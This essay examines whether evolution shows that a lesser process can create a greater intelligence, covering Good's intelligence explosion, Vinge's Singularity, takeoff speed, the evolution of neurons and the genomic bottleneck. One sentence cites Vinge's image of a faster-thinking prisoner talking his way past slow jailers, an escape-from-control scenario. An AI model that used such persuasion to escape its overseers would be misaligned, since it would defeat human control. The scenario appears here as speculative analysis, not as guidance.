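# Biological evolution as an analogy for a lesser intelligence creating a greater one

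## What is the analogy, and what is it used to argue?

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more offspring become more common. It has no foresight. A mutation spreads because it helps its carriers reproduce now, whatever its later effects. Yet over billions of years natural selection produced cells, then neurons, then human brains, which design things far faster than it can. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat that history as a precedent. They argue that since a process without a mind made minds that outperform it at design, human minds may be able to make machines that outperform humans.

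People draw several conclusions from the analogy, ranging from the modest claim that machines as intelligent as humans are possible to the dramatic claim that such machines will soon become far more intelligent than humans. The history of evolution does not support these conclusions equally well.

### The terms

An optimisation process is any process that searches among possibilities and favours those that score better on some criterion. Natural selection is one, because mutation and recombination supply the possibilities and reproductive success is the criterion. An engineer's comparison of bridge designs by strength and cost is another. Because the definition does not require a mind, it lets us compare selection with engineers as designers without implying that selection thinks.

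When an optimisation process builds something that learns, there are two processes to distinguish. The outer process builds the learner, and the inner process is the learning and thinking that the learner does. In humans, the outer process is natural selection, which works through changes in genes over many thousands of generations. The inner process takes place in one brain during one lifetime, such as when a child learns to talk or a mechanic works out why an engine will not start.

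An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which each AI system designs a more capable successor and capability rises very rapidly. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Takeoff may be gradual or sudden, and an intelligence explosion could make it sudden.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea of the explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one. The version that later writers quote appeared six years afterwards, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Its steps are these:

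1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that humans need ever make.

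If a machine beats every human at every intellectual task, as the definition requires, then it beats every human at designing machines. That alone does not show that it can design a machine better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies the missing step in *The Singularity* (2010). Humans made the first such machine, so it is no better than the best machine that humans can make. A superior designer can exceed that best, so the machine can design one better than itself. "Design" here has to cover whatever method the humans used, including methods such as training, in which nobody specifies the result part by part. Extending the argument to later machines in the series requires a further assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

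Good had used evolution in an essay a few years earlier, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), to consider how hard the first machine would be to build, but it plays no part in the argument above. He observed that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only a million of them in human form. He inferred that the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from the lizard to the baby would then take many times the expense, and getting from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton only a small percentage more. Engineers could educate the result, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a far larger and more economical machine.

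The inference treats the time evolution took to produce something as a measure of how hard it is for engineers to build. This assumption may be wrong. Natural selection may have been slow to reach the lizard because for most of that time nothing rewarded steps in that direction, and quick to get from there to humans because structures that had evolved for other purposes were already available. Good considered whether there might be a ceiling just above human intelligence. Perhaps a brain with too many neurons runs into insuperable problems of organisation, which would explain why people are not much cleverer than they are. He preferred more bodily explanations, such as that the head may be about as large as it can be before a human becomes top-heavy. Machines need not share a limit of that kind, and Good thought it "odds on" that they face no ceiling at all. He guessed that an ultraintelligent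 machine would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought one more probable than not within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without one, which counts against his estimate of the difficulty but not against the logic of the explosion.

### Vinge's comparison

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made evolution central in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. By "the Singularity" he meant the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and existing models of the future stop working. He quoted Good's passage, including its proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell its makers how to control it, and complained that Good had not pursued the more disturbing consequences. The best analogy he could find for what the Singularity would be like was the evolutionary past.

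Vinge argued that animals can adapt to problems and even make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection allows. For them, "the world acts as its own simulator", because a new variant is tested only by whether the animals that have it survive. Humans can use a mental model of the world to test a course of action and reject it before acting on it. Vinge wrote that this lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines could run such simulations much faster still, and he expected the result to differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from the lower animals.

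The two halves of the comparison differ. The move from natural selection to human thought changed the method, since people could try things in their heads instead of in the world. The move from human thought to machine thought, as Vinge describes it here, only speeds up the same method. Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge insists on this difference. He calls a mind that merely thinks faster "weak superhumanity" and reserves "strong superhumanity" for something more than a faster human-equivalent mind. He also asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

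So the evolutionary comparison supports predicting a break as deep as the one between animals and humans only if machines also think in some better way. Vinge believed that they would, but the history of animals and humans does not by itself show it. Speed alone could still matter a great deal. Vinge imagines a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does, and has little doubt that the prisoner would talk his way out within some years, as he experiences them.

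### Four inferences

Good and Vinge both move quickly from one claim to the next. Their arguments involve at least four separate inferences, and a reader can accept some and reject the others.

1. Creation: a lesser process can create a greater intelligence.
2. Feasibility: humans can do this with machines, at a cost they can bear.
3. Speed: the result will work much faster than its maker.
4. Continuation: the result will make something better in its turn, and the steps will go on and accelerate.

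The claim that a lesser intelligence can create a greater one needs the least support, because a single case refutes the principle that a maker must be at least as intelligent as what it makes. Human evolution looks like such a case, though there is some doubt about what counts as making. Chalmers grants in a footnote that evolution might be an "indirect example" of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, by reproduction, variation and selection, but by "creation" he means something more direct. Our ape ancestors did not design us. If the maker is instead natural selection, it is odd to call it a "lesser intelligence", since it arguably has no intelligence at all. Human evolution is good evidence that greater intelligence can come from something lesser, but the conclusion that a designer can deliberately produce something more intelligent than itself also requires the premise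 that a designer can do whatever a blind process can.

The analogy is also used to argue that building AI is feasible. Chalmers's evolutionary argument has two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution did so, then humans can produce AI within centuries. The second premise relies on the idea that evolution worked without forethought, so creatures who have some should be able to do the job much faster. It fails if evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to reproduce. Luck is hard to rule out because of an observation selection effect: whether intelligence evolves on most habitable planets or on almost none, anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it did. The existence of human intelligence also shows that it is possible, but not how many resources are needed to produce it. A search that occupied a whole planet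 for billions of years might take more resources than humans could ever gather, unless their methods shorten it drastically.

Evolution supports the speed inference less than it may seem to. Brains solve design problems faster than natural selection does, but it doesn't follow that whatever brains make will be faster than brains. The better reason, which doesn't depend on evolutionary history, is that electronic components switch much faster than neurons. Good estimated the likely advantage in pulse speed at a factor of about a million, though he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably also have to do a vast amount of work in parallel. The benefit of greater speed also depends on how fast the machine's surroundings change. Hutter notes that if an agent and its surroundings speed up together, their interaction does not change. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think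 about each observation but receives fewer observations for every hour of its own thinking. A machine that designs aircraft a million times faster than a human team would still have to wait for wind tunnel tests, unless it could simulate the air well enough to do without them.

Continuation is the most demanding of the four. It first requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce geniuses. Software and machine learning look more promising, because developers can usually improve a program or learning algorithm that already works.

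Continuation also needs the proportionality thesis. Chalmers considers a case of diminishing returns in which a 10 per cent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. These gains compound to a total of about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. If instead computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and the machines doing the work speed up accordingly, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The whole infinite series would take four years, though physical limits would stop it well before then. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion. Whether an endless run of improvements adds up to a small gain or, in theory, an infinite one within a few years therefore depends on how the returns behave.

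Hutter adds two reasons for caution. First, some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, have a best possible performance, beyond which more speed adds no intelligence. He doubts that humans are anywhere near such a limit in the wider world, but cannot rule it out. Second, he finds an intelligence explosion implausible in a society of software minds with fixed computing resources, even if their algorithms improve. The pace of the process would then depend on the supply of hardware. Evolution provides little evidence on these points because it includes only one handover, from natural selection to human designers, which cannot show how a series of handovers would go.

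### The form of the argument, and its levels

Most arguments from evolution to AI have the same form. Evolution has some property X, and AI development is sufficiently like evolution, so AI development will have X or something close to it. In the argument about feasibility, X is reaching human-level intelligence without foresight. Another well-known argument is that the short evolutionary distance between apes and humans suggests AI takeoff will be sudden. In that argument, X is a jump in capability after a small change. These arguments depend mostly on the premise that the two processes are alike, and they have to be alike in the respect that matters for X. For example, two processes can both search blindly through many designs but do so at very different speeds.

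The level of a comparison therefore matters. Some comparisons concern the outer process, such as what it searches through, what it favours and how much searching it needed. Others concern the inner process, for example by comparing the number of neurons in a brain with the size of an artificial network. A third group compares only effects, for instance how abruptly humans came to dominate other species with how abruptly AI might transform an economy. Evidence at one level does not automatically apply to another. An artificial network could closely resemble a brain even if its developers arrived at it through a process that barely resembled natural selection, and a sudden change in effects need not reflect a sudden change in intelligence.

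Vinge's comparison is odd because it mixes the two levels. Its first half compares an outer process (natural selection) with an inner one (human thought), while its second half compares two inner processes. Good's lizard example stays at the outer level, because it uses the history of the search that built brains as a guide to the search that engineers face.

Evolution and AI development differ in speed, targeting and technology, which complicates arguments at every level. Natural selection works over generations, whereas engineers can revise a design within days. Natural selection favours intelligence only where it helps organisms leave more offspring, while AI developers aim at capability directly. Brains have to grow from cells, run on food and fit inside a skull, but engineers can copy a finished machine exactly, enlarge it or rewrite it. These differences do not all affect the arguments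 in the same way. A difference that undermines a forecast based on evolution's timetable may strengthen the case that people will do better than evolution did.

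## How did cells give rise to neurons and brains?

The claim that cells produced neurons can refer to two different histories. In one, single-celled organisms evolved into animals with nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years. In the other, a fertilised egg gives rise to a brain in each individual. Most uses of the analogy don't clearly distinguish the two. Only in the evolutionary history did a process without foresight produce something new, because a growing brain follows instructions that selection has already accumulated.

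Natural selection affects a brain's wiring only indirectly, through the genome. It changes which genes are common in a population, and those genes guide how the wiring forms as the brain grows. Growth therefore links the outer process of natural selection to the inner process in a brain.

### Sensing and responding without neurons

A neuron receives signals, carries them along its length as changes in voltage, and passes them to other cells. It usually passes them on at a synapse, a junction where one cell releases a chemical that its neighbour detects. Single cells do much of this on a smaller scale. *What is it like to be a choanoflagellate?* (Ros-Rocher and Brunet, 2023) divides a cell's response into three steps. A receptor molecule detects the stimulus, a chain of reactions inside the cell converts it into chemical activity, and the cell then acts, for example by swimming, contracting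 or changing shape.

Electrical signalling is also older than neurons. Cells keep a voltage across their outer membrane, and proteins called ion channels open to let charged atoms through. Some channels open when the voltage changes, so one opening can trigger the next and send a pulse along the membrane. In the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas*, a touch lets calcium in at the base of the flagellum (the whip-like tail it swims with), and voltage-gated channels turn this into the same general kind of pulse that neurons use. Bacteria may also send electrical messages to one another, according to Scientific American's *Bacteria Can Convey Electrical Messages the Same Way Neurons Do*.

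The most informative single cells are the choanoflagellates, the closest living relatives of animals. Each is egg-shaped, with a flagellum and a collar of fine projections that traps bacteria. *Salpingoeca rosetta* moves towards oxygen by alternating straight runs with random turns, and finds bacteria by the acidity they produce. Colonies of another species, *Choanoeca flexa*, turn inside out when it suddenly gets dark. Choanoflagellate genomes contain relatives of many genes that neurons depend on, including those for voltage-gated channels, for proteins found on both sides of a synapse, and for receptors that detect glutamate and serotonin, which neurons use as signals. The common ancestor of animals and choanoflagellates had no neurons, but it probably had the genes that both groups share. The shared genes do not show what the proteins did in that ancestor, and Ros-Rocher and Brunet point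 out that biochemists still need to test whether the choanoflagellate versions respond to the same chemicals.

More recent work adds behavioural evidence to the genetic evidence. In *Electrical signaling and coordinated behavior in the closest relative of animals*, Colgren and Burkhardt (2025) bred a line of *S. rosetta* that makes a protein for tracking calcium inside the cell. They used it to identify a previously unknown behaviour in which cells stop beating their flagella in association with electrical signalling. The study provides evidence that cells in a colony coordinate, whereas Ros-Rocher and Brunet knew of no such evidence two years earlier.

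Sponges and placozoans have no neurons, but they have much of the molecular machinery that neurons use. *A Post-Synaptic Scaffold at the Origin of the Animal Kingdom* (2007) reports that the sponge *Amphimedon queenslandica* has relatives of nearly all the proteins on the receiving side of a synapse. It lacks one important family, the receptors that open an ion channel when glutamate arrives. A later study, *Co-expression of synaptic genes in the sponge Amphimedon queenslandica* (2019), rechecked the gene list and found no good support for several earlier identifications, including serotonin and dopamine receptors, so the sponge's set of synaptic genes is substantial but smaller than it first appeared.

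Placozoans come closer to having neurons. They are flat marine animals about a millimetre across that glide over surfaces. Some of their cells release peptides, short chains of amino acids, which spread to nearby cells and make the animal contract, detach from a surface or change the beating of its cilia. Najle, Grau-Bové and colleagues (2023), in *Stepwise emergence of the neuronal gene expression program in early animal evolution*, recorded which genes were active in more than 65,000 individual cells from four kinds of placozoan. They found fourteen types of peptide-releasing cell that use parts of the neuron's gene programme, including genes for the scaffold on the sending side of a synapse. These cells also develop from precursors whose active genes resemble those of developing neurons. Sponges and comb jellies lack this shared pattern.

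Najle and colleagues conclude that important groups of neuronal genes were already working together before the neurons of jellyfish, insects and vertebrates appeared. These genes were originally used for chemical signalling between neighbouring cells. On this account, the neuron arose mostly by combining existing components in a new way. Cells that already released peptides acquired long projections and synapses, which let them signal to specific cells at a distance. Some biologists, however, suspect that the placozoan lineage once had a nervous system and lost it, in which case the peptide-releasing cells of placozoans could be remnants of neurons.

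### One origin or two?

Comb jellies, or ctenophores, are the main difficulty for any simple account of how neurons evolved. These transparent marine predators swim by beating rows of cilia. They have nerves and muscles, but they may belong to the first lineage that split from all other animals. For more than a century, most zoologists gave that position to sponges. In 2008, Casey Dunn and colleagues compared genes from 77 organisms and put comb jellies there instead, and the dispute has continued since.

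Sequence comparisons have given conflicting answers, so researchers have looked for other evidence. *Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals* (Schultz, Haddock and colleagues, 2023) examines which genes sit together on the same chromosomes, because these arrangements change less often than gene sequences and rarely change back. Copley (2025), in *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies*, objects that the study's statistical test treated all species as equally distant from each other, which made the shared arrangements look more significant than they are. A widely reported November 2025 paper by Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King supported sponges, but they requested its withdrawal because of errors in the analysis, and Thorp announced the retraction in *Science* (*Retraction*, 2026). *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life*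 (2026) finds the debate no closer to an end.

Knowing whether comb jellies or sponges split off first from other animals would not by itself settle how many times neurons evolved. If comb jellies split off first, then either neurons evolved twice, or they evolved once and both sponges and placozoans lost them. If sponges split off first, a single origin is more plausible because it requires only one loss, in placozoans, but neurons could still have evolved twice.

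The comb jelly's nervous system offers a different kind of evidence. Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023), in *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore*, used electron microscopy to reconstruct part of a young *Mnemiopsis leidyi* in three dimensions. All five neurons they traced in the net under its skin shared one continuous outer membrane, forming a fused structure called a syncytium. These neurons had no synapses between them, but the net had synapses onto the cells that drive the beating combs and received synapses from some sensory cells. The team also injected a fluorescent dye into one cell of two-celled embryos. Half of each animal's body later glowed, but the nerve-net cells glowed throughout the whole body, as they would if the dye could move freely within a single connected membrane.

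The finding revives an idea that most biologists had abandoned, though only for one tissue in one animal. In the nineteenth century, Camillo Golgi held that nervous systems are continuous networks, while Santiago Ramón y Cajal held that they consist of separate cells. Electron microscopy settled the question in Cajal's favour in the 1950s. A continuous nerve net looks very unlike other nervous systems, but that does not establish that it evolved separately. Burkhardt and colleagues think the resemblance between comb-jelly nets and other nerve nets may be only superficial, though they leave open how many times nervous systems evolved. They studied only one species, at an early stage of life.

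The fused net is weak evidence that comb jelly neurons had a separate origin. *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* (2023) argues for a separate origin, but mainly from the comb jellies' unusual synapses, signalling chemicals and gene activity, and it considers the fusion more likely to be a later specialisation. Synapses can also be missing in other animals. *Revisiting nerve nets* (2026) describes a net in *Hydra*, a freshwater relative of jellyfish, where microscopists found no synapses among 20 interconnected neurons. These neurons may instead exchange current through direct channels. By contrast, *Mass spectrometry of short peptides reveals common features of metazoan peptidergic neurons* (2022) argues for common ancestry, because it finds that the peptide-releasing neurons of comb jellies and jellyfish use most of the same genes to make, release and break down their peptides.

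If neurons evolved twice, that would suggest evolution could produce them fairly readily once animals existed. However, both lineages would have started with the same inherited channels, receptors and signalling proteins, so the two origins would not be fully independent.

### From the first cells to humans

The main dates, some of them very approximate, are:

- at least 3.5 billion years ago: the first cells
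- about 800 to 600 million years ago: the first animals, and some time afterwards the first neurons
- about 500 million years ago: the first vertebrates
- about 100 million years ago: the first placental mammals, which already had the basic layout of the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain
- a few hundred thousand years ago: *Homo sapiens*

The range for animals comes from Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* (2026), and the three later dates come from the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. Neurons leave little trace in early rocks, so their date depends on the animal family tree and on estimates of when its branches split, which disagree. Najle and colleagues cite an age of 750 to 800 million years for placozoans, while *Independent origins of spicules reconcile paleontological and molecular evidence* (2026) puts the origin of sponges at only 615 to 579 million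 years ago. By any of these estimates, no organism had neurons for roughly the first four fifths of life's history. The five major groups of animals then appeared within perhaps tens of millions of years.

### How one egg becomes a brain

Nearly every cell in an embryo carries the same genome. Cells become different because they switch on different genes, depending on their history and the chemicals around them. Cells following local rules can therefore build a large structure without any of them containing a plan of the whole.

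The number of neurons comes from rules about cell division. In the wall of the early brain, each precursor cell first divides into two more precursors, so their number doubles with each round. Later, a typical division produces one precursor and one cell that will either become a neuron or divide to produce neurons. Repeating the simple instruction to double can produce a very large number of cells. Starting from one cell, 37 rounds would yield more than 130 billion, and one extra round would double that total without any new instruction for the extra cells.

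A neuron's position comes from rules about how it moves. In the neocortex, young neurons climb outwards along the stretched bodies of the precursor cells. Later-born neurons pass the earlier ones and settle above them, so when a neuron is born largely determines its layer.

To connect with other cells, each neuron sends out a fibre, the axon, whose tip turns towards some chemicals and away from others. In fibres from the eye, sensitivity to a repellent changes gradually from one side of the retina to the other, and the amount of repellent changes gradually across the region of the brain they enter. The more sensitive a fibre is, the less repellent there is where it settles. Two gradients, which a handful of genes can set up, therefore arrange a very large number of fibres in the same order as in the eye. The young brain also makes more connections than it keeps, and electrical activity, some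 of which begins before the eyes open, helps determine which ones last.

### Why the genome cannot be a wiring list

A simple calculation shows that a human brain has to grow by rules of this kind. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and can carry 2 bits, so the genome can hold 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. (People carry two copies, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds little.) The brain has about 86 billion neurons (*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, 2024) and on the order of 10^14 synapses.

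The human genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. Identifying one target among 86 billion neurons takes log₂(86 billion), or about 36 bits, so listing the targets of 10^14 synapses would take 3.6 × 10^15 bits, or about 450 terabytes. That is roughly 600,000 times the size of the entire genome, which also has to encode the rest of the body.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, made this argument with slightly rounder numbers and named the mismatch the genomic bottleneck. He puts the shortfall at a factor of a million or more, though his own figures give a little under half a million. The argument holds at either ratio, and it holds for a shorter list too. Ignoring the order in which each neuron's targets are listed would save about a quarter. If each neuron could connect only to 10,000 near neighbours, each target would need about 13 bits instead of 36, but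 the list would still be more than 200,000 times the size of the genome. Adding the strength of each connection would make it longer.

A genome has room to specify every connection in a small nervous system. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, wired in largely the same way in every individual of an inbred strain. A complete table of which neuron connects to which needs only about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. The human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons as the worm, but the human genome is only some thirty times larger, because evolution enlarged brains mostly by reusing instructions.

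The human genome therefore encodes compact rules for growth and for learning. It is too small to list most of the brain's connections individually, but that doesn't mean experience must supply the rest. The figure of 3.6 × 10^15 bits is for an arbitrary wiring diagram, in which no connection gives any clue to another, and real brains are full of repetition. Zador's simplest example is a rule that every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, which determines all the wiring in a grid of any size without any input from experience. Some details may also be left to chance, because many different arrangements work equally well.

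Animal behaviour is direct evidence that short genomes can encode elaborate abilities. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) gives the further example of newly hatched turtles, which head for the sea. None of these animals has had time to learn the behaviour from many examples.

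Zador explains when selection should favour innate behaviour and when it should favour learning. In his example, two species perform equally well as adults, but one is born at 98 per cent of that level, while the other starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to learn. The first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and it can breed sooner. Selection favours learning when conditions change too quickly for genetic change to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Innate behaviour and learning often work together. Young rats form an internal map on their first trip out of the nest, so the ability to map is innate, but what goes on the map depends on where they live.

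Zador also concludes that the bottleneck may help animals, because rules that pass through it have to be general enough to be reused. He notes that the human genome could have been larger, since the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times its size. This is suggestive, but a larger genome need not contain more useful instructions, and the size of the lungfish genome does not show that selection kept the human genome small to benefit the brain.

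### Testing the bottleneck in artificial networks

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested whether a small set of rules can produce a network that works without training. An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight, and learning normally means adjusting the weights. In the experiment, a small g-network (for genome) generated the weights of a larger p-network (for phenotype), which performed the task.

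Every unit in the p-network has a label, a string of binary digits that plays the part of the molecular tags on a real neuron. The g-network takes the labels of two units and returns the weight of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair builds the whole p-network, much as growth builds a brain. The aim is to minimise

J = E₀(G) + γH(G),

where E₀(G) is the error that the p-network makes before any training of its own, H(G) is the size of the genome G, and γ sets how much size counts against error. In practice Shuvaev and colleagues fixed the size and minimised the error.

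They trained the pair in rounds. The p-network practised the task briefly, the g-network learned to approximate the improved weights, and its approximation became the starting point for the next round. On handwritten digits they ran 500 rounds. They then measured how well a freshly generated p-network did before further practice:

| Task | Reduction in parameters | Accuracy at "birth" | Accuracy after ordinary training |
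|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on either task. For the digits, 1,973 parameters replaced 636,010. When the experimenters shuffled the generated weights, initial accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so the g-network had encoded where each weight belongs, not just the right mixture of weights. In the video game BeamRider, performance remained nearly as high after a reduction of about 3,500-fold.

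The results on learning were more mixed. A network with a good start did not learn the photograph task any faster afterwards, but followed the same curve from a higher point. Starting from weights generated for digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothing. But when the team carried over only the first layer of the photograph network to a task with house numbers, the compressed version reached 50 per cent accuracy in about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Early layers tend to detect general features, which short rules would plausibly preserve best.

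Compression also changed behaviour in a simulation where a cheetah earns reward for running forwards. Ordinary training often produced cheetahs that tumbled on their heads or slid on their backs. Cheetahs controlled by networks that had passed through a bottleneck of only 4.9-fold compression ran normally, and they adapted faster when the experimenters raised gravity by half. This fits Zador's suggestion that a tight limit favours general solutions, although the evidence comes from one simulated body.

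The experiment shows that compact rules can encode competence, but it is a loose model of evolution. Both networks improved by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces error. What the p-network learned in one round also passed into the genome for the next, whereas what animals learn is not encoded in their genes. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge both departures and describe natural evolution as slow and inefficient by comparison. The reductions of a few thousandfold are also far short of 600,000-fold. The researchers have a reason to expect their method to scale, since the smallest workable genome grows with the length of the labels, and doubling the number of units adds only one digit to each label. Whether such a small genome could hold rules for anything as varied as human behaviour remains untested.

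Later work has extended the model. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version whose genome encodes a range of likely values for each weight instead of a single one, which is closer to biology, where growth is partly random. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies the method to a network that gains new modules as it learns a series of tasks. When the network learned its weights directly, the newest modules had irregular wiring that was hard to compress. Weights that came through the bottleneck kept a simple structure in both old and new modules, on two different kinds of task.

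## Can a lesser intelligence create a greater one?

Many people feel that a maker cannot give what it lacks. On this view, humans cannot build a machine more intelligent than themselves, because the extra intelligence would have to come from nowhere. Human evolution looks like a counterexample, but how strong it is depends on which version of the intuition is meant and on whether natural selection counts as an intelligence.

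### The intuition

In the third of his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes argued that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. A stone, for example, can only come from something that has everything the stone has, either in the same form or in a higher one. He used the principle to argue that his idea of an infinite God must come from God, because a finite mind could not have invented it.

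Descartes ranked things by how real they are, not how intelligent. He placed God above finite things such as minds and bodies, and finite things above their properties. A person and a machine that outthinks every person are both finite, so his principle does not obviously forbid the person from making the machine. To forbid it, the principle would also have to apply to intelligence, and it plainly does not apply to many other abilities. In *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, on his site The Technium, technology writer Kevin Kelly points out that people have built machines that run faster, see further, dive deeper and calculate more quickly than they can.

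Ada Lovelace applied a similar thought to computers before anyone had built one. In her notes from the early 1840s on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, she held that the Engine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* recounts that she also warned against "exaggerated ideas" of its powers, and that in 1887 the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce complained that reasoning machines had no originality and could not find their own problems. Alan Turing answered Lovelace in 1950, suggesting that people can order a computer to be original by programming it to produce answers they cannot predict.

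Unpredictable answers are not necessarily good ones. But Turing's reply points to a gap in Lovelace's argument, because people can know how to order a search without knowing what it will find. Someone who does not know the factors of a large number can still write a program that finds them. What people "know how to order" therefore includes searching and learning, which may produce results well beyond what they could have worked out themselves.

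François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for deep learning, raised a different objection in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He accepted that civilisation as a whole might build an AI more intelligent than any one person, but denied that an individual human could. On whether superhuman AIs could develop AI greater than themselves, he wrote, "No, no more than any of us can."

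Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to that passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that Chollet's conclusion needs some premise, such as that a single agent working alone cannot get much further on a problem than a civilisation that has put a lot of effort into it. Chess is a counterexample to that as a general rule. People had put centuries of effort into the game when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who applies the premise to building AI has to explain why that problem is different from chess.

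Chollet also took the limits of the cleverest people as evidence about the limits of machines. If problem-solving ability depended mainly on the brain, he argued, people with extremely high IQs would be solving problems that others thought unsolvable and taking over the world. Yudkowsky replied that the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build a rocket doesn't show that humans cannot reach the Moon. Humans are a narrow sample of possible minds, because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If a new mental ability needed ten gene variants, each present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for selection to favour the variants effectively. Complex biological machinery is therefore nearly the same in everyone, and a genius has roughly the same kind of brain as other people.

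These replies show that the human record does not rule out a machine that designs something better than itself, but not that anyone can build one. Yudkowsky said he was testing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

### Evolution as the counterexample

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used evolution to argue that an intelligence can create one greater than itself. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he gave evolution an IQ only slightly above zero. He thought of intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, and evolution is extremely slow. Humans created a great deal in a few thousand years, so by this standard they are far more intelligent than the process that produced them. Kurzweil expected humans' own creations to surpass them within decades.

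His ranking depends heavily on treating speed as part of intelligence. Evolution produced immune systems, eyes and brains, and no engineer can yet build a living equivalent of any of them from raw materials. If we measured a designer by what it can eventually produce, however long it takes, evolution might rank above us. In that case, a slow but very capable designer made a quicker one, which would not contradict the intuition that a maker cannot give what it lacks.

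Kelly calls the making of something greater than the maker "up-creation". He describes natural selection as a very dumb process, governed only by whether something lives or dies, that gave its products a power it lacked. This conclusion could be avoided, he notes, if human intelligence came from a still greater intelligence behind the universe. Every mind would then be a reduced version of something above it, and the lesser would never create the greater. Kelly sets this view aside partly because it doesn't help anyone trying to program an intelligent machine.

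Kelly accepts that evolution is a case of up-creation, but he does not think it shows that humans can do the same. He argues that a mind probably has to be above some threshold of intelligence to create a superior one. A frog has some intelligence but could not write a program that guides a frog-like head to catch flies, let alone one that plays chess, and a chimpanzee probably could not create a mind either. People assume, he says, "with much hubris and without any proof", that human minds working together are above the threshold. He suspects that they are confusing the ability to imagine a greater mind in vague outline with the ability to build one. On a cosmic scale, humans may be hardly better at up-creation than chimpanzees, and differ mainly in being able to picture a level they cannot reach.

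Kelly also describes an optimistic alternative, in which humans have already passed a single universal threshold and can create the next level of mind, which can create the next, until every possible mind is within reach. He regards this as an act of faith. Four billion years of biology are evidence that great things can come from lesser ones, but not that all possible things can come from humans in particular.

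Kelly's reading of the AI record is less convincing. He calls the evidence for up-creation by humans "negative and bleak". He discounts even Deep Blue, the one promising case he mentions, arguing that Kasparov was badly shaken in the second game because he suspected a human was behind one of the machine's moves. But chess and Go programs went on to beat the best players without any such confusion. His caveat also applies most clearly to a mind that designs another by understanding how minds work. People who set up a search only need a way to produce candidates and tell which ones do better. That may require less intelligence than designing the result directly, although it could require far more computing.

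### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann had already looked for a related threshold in the 1940s. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he was struck by a difference between machines and organisms. A factory is more complicated than the things it makes, so if machines could only make other machines this way, each generation would be simpler than the last. Organisms reproduce without this decline, and their descendants can become more complex over time. Von Neumann wanted to know how complex a machine would have to be to do the same. He presented his theory in five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, and Arthur Burks later edited and completed his work as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

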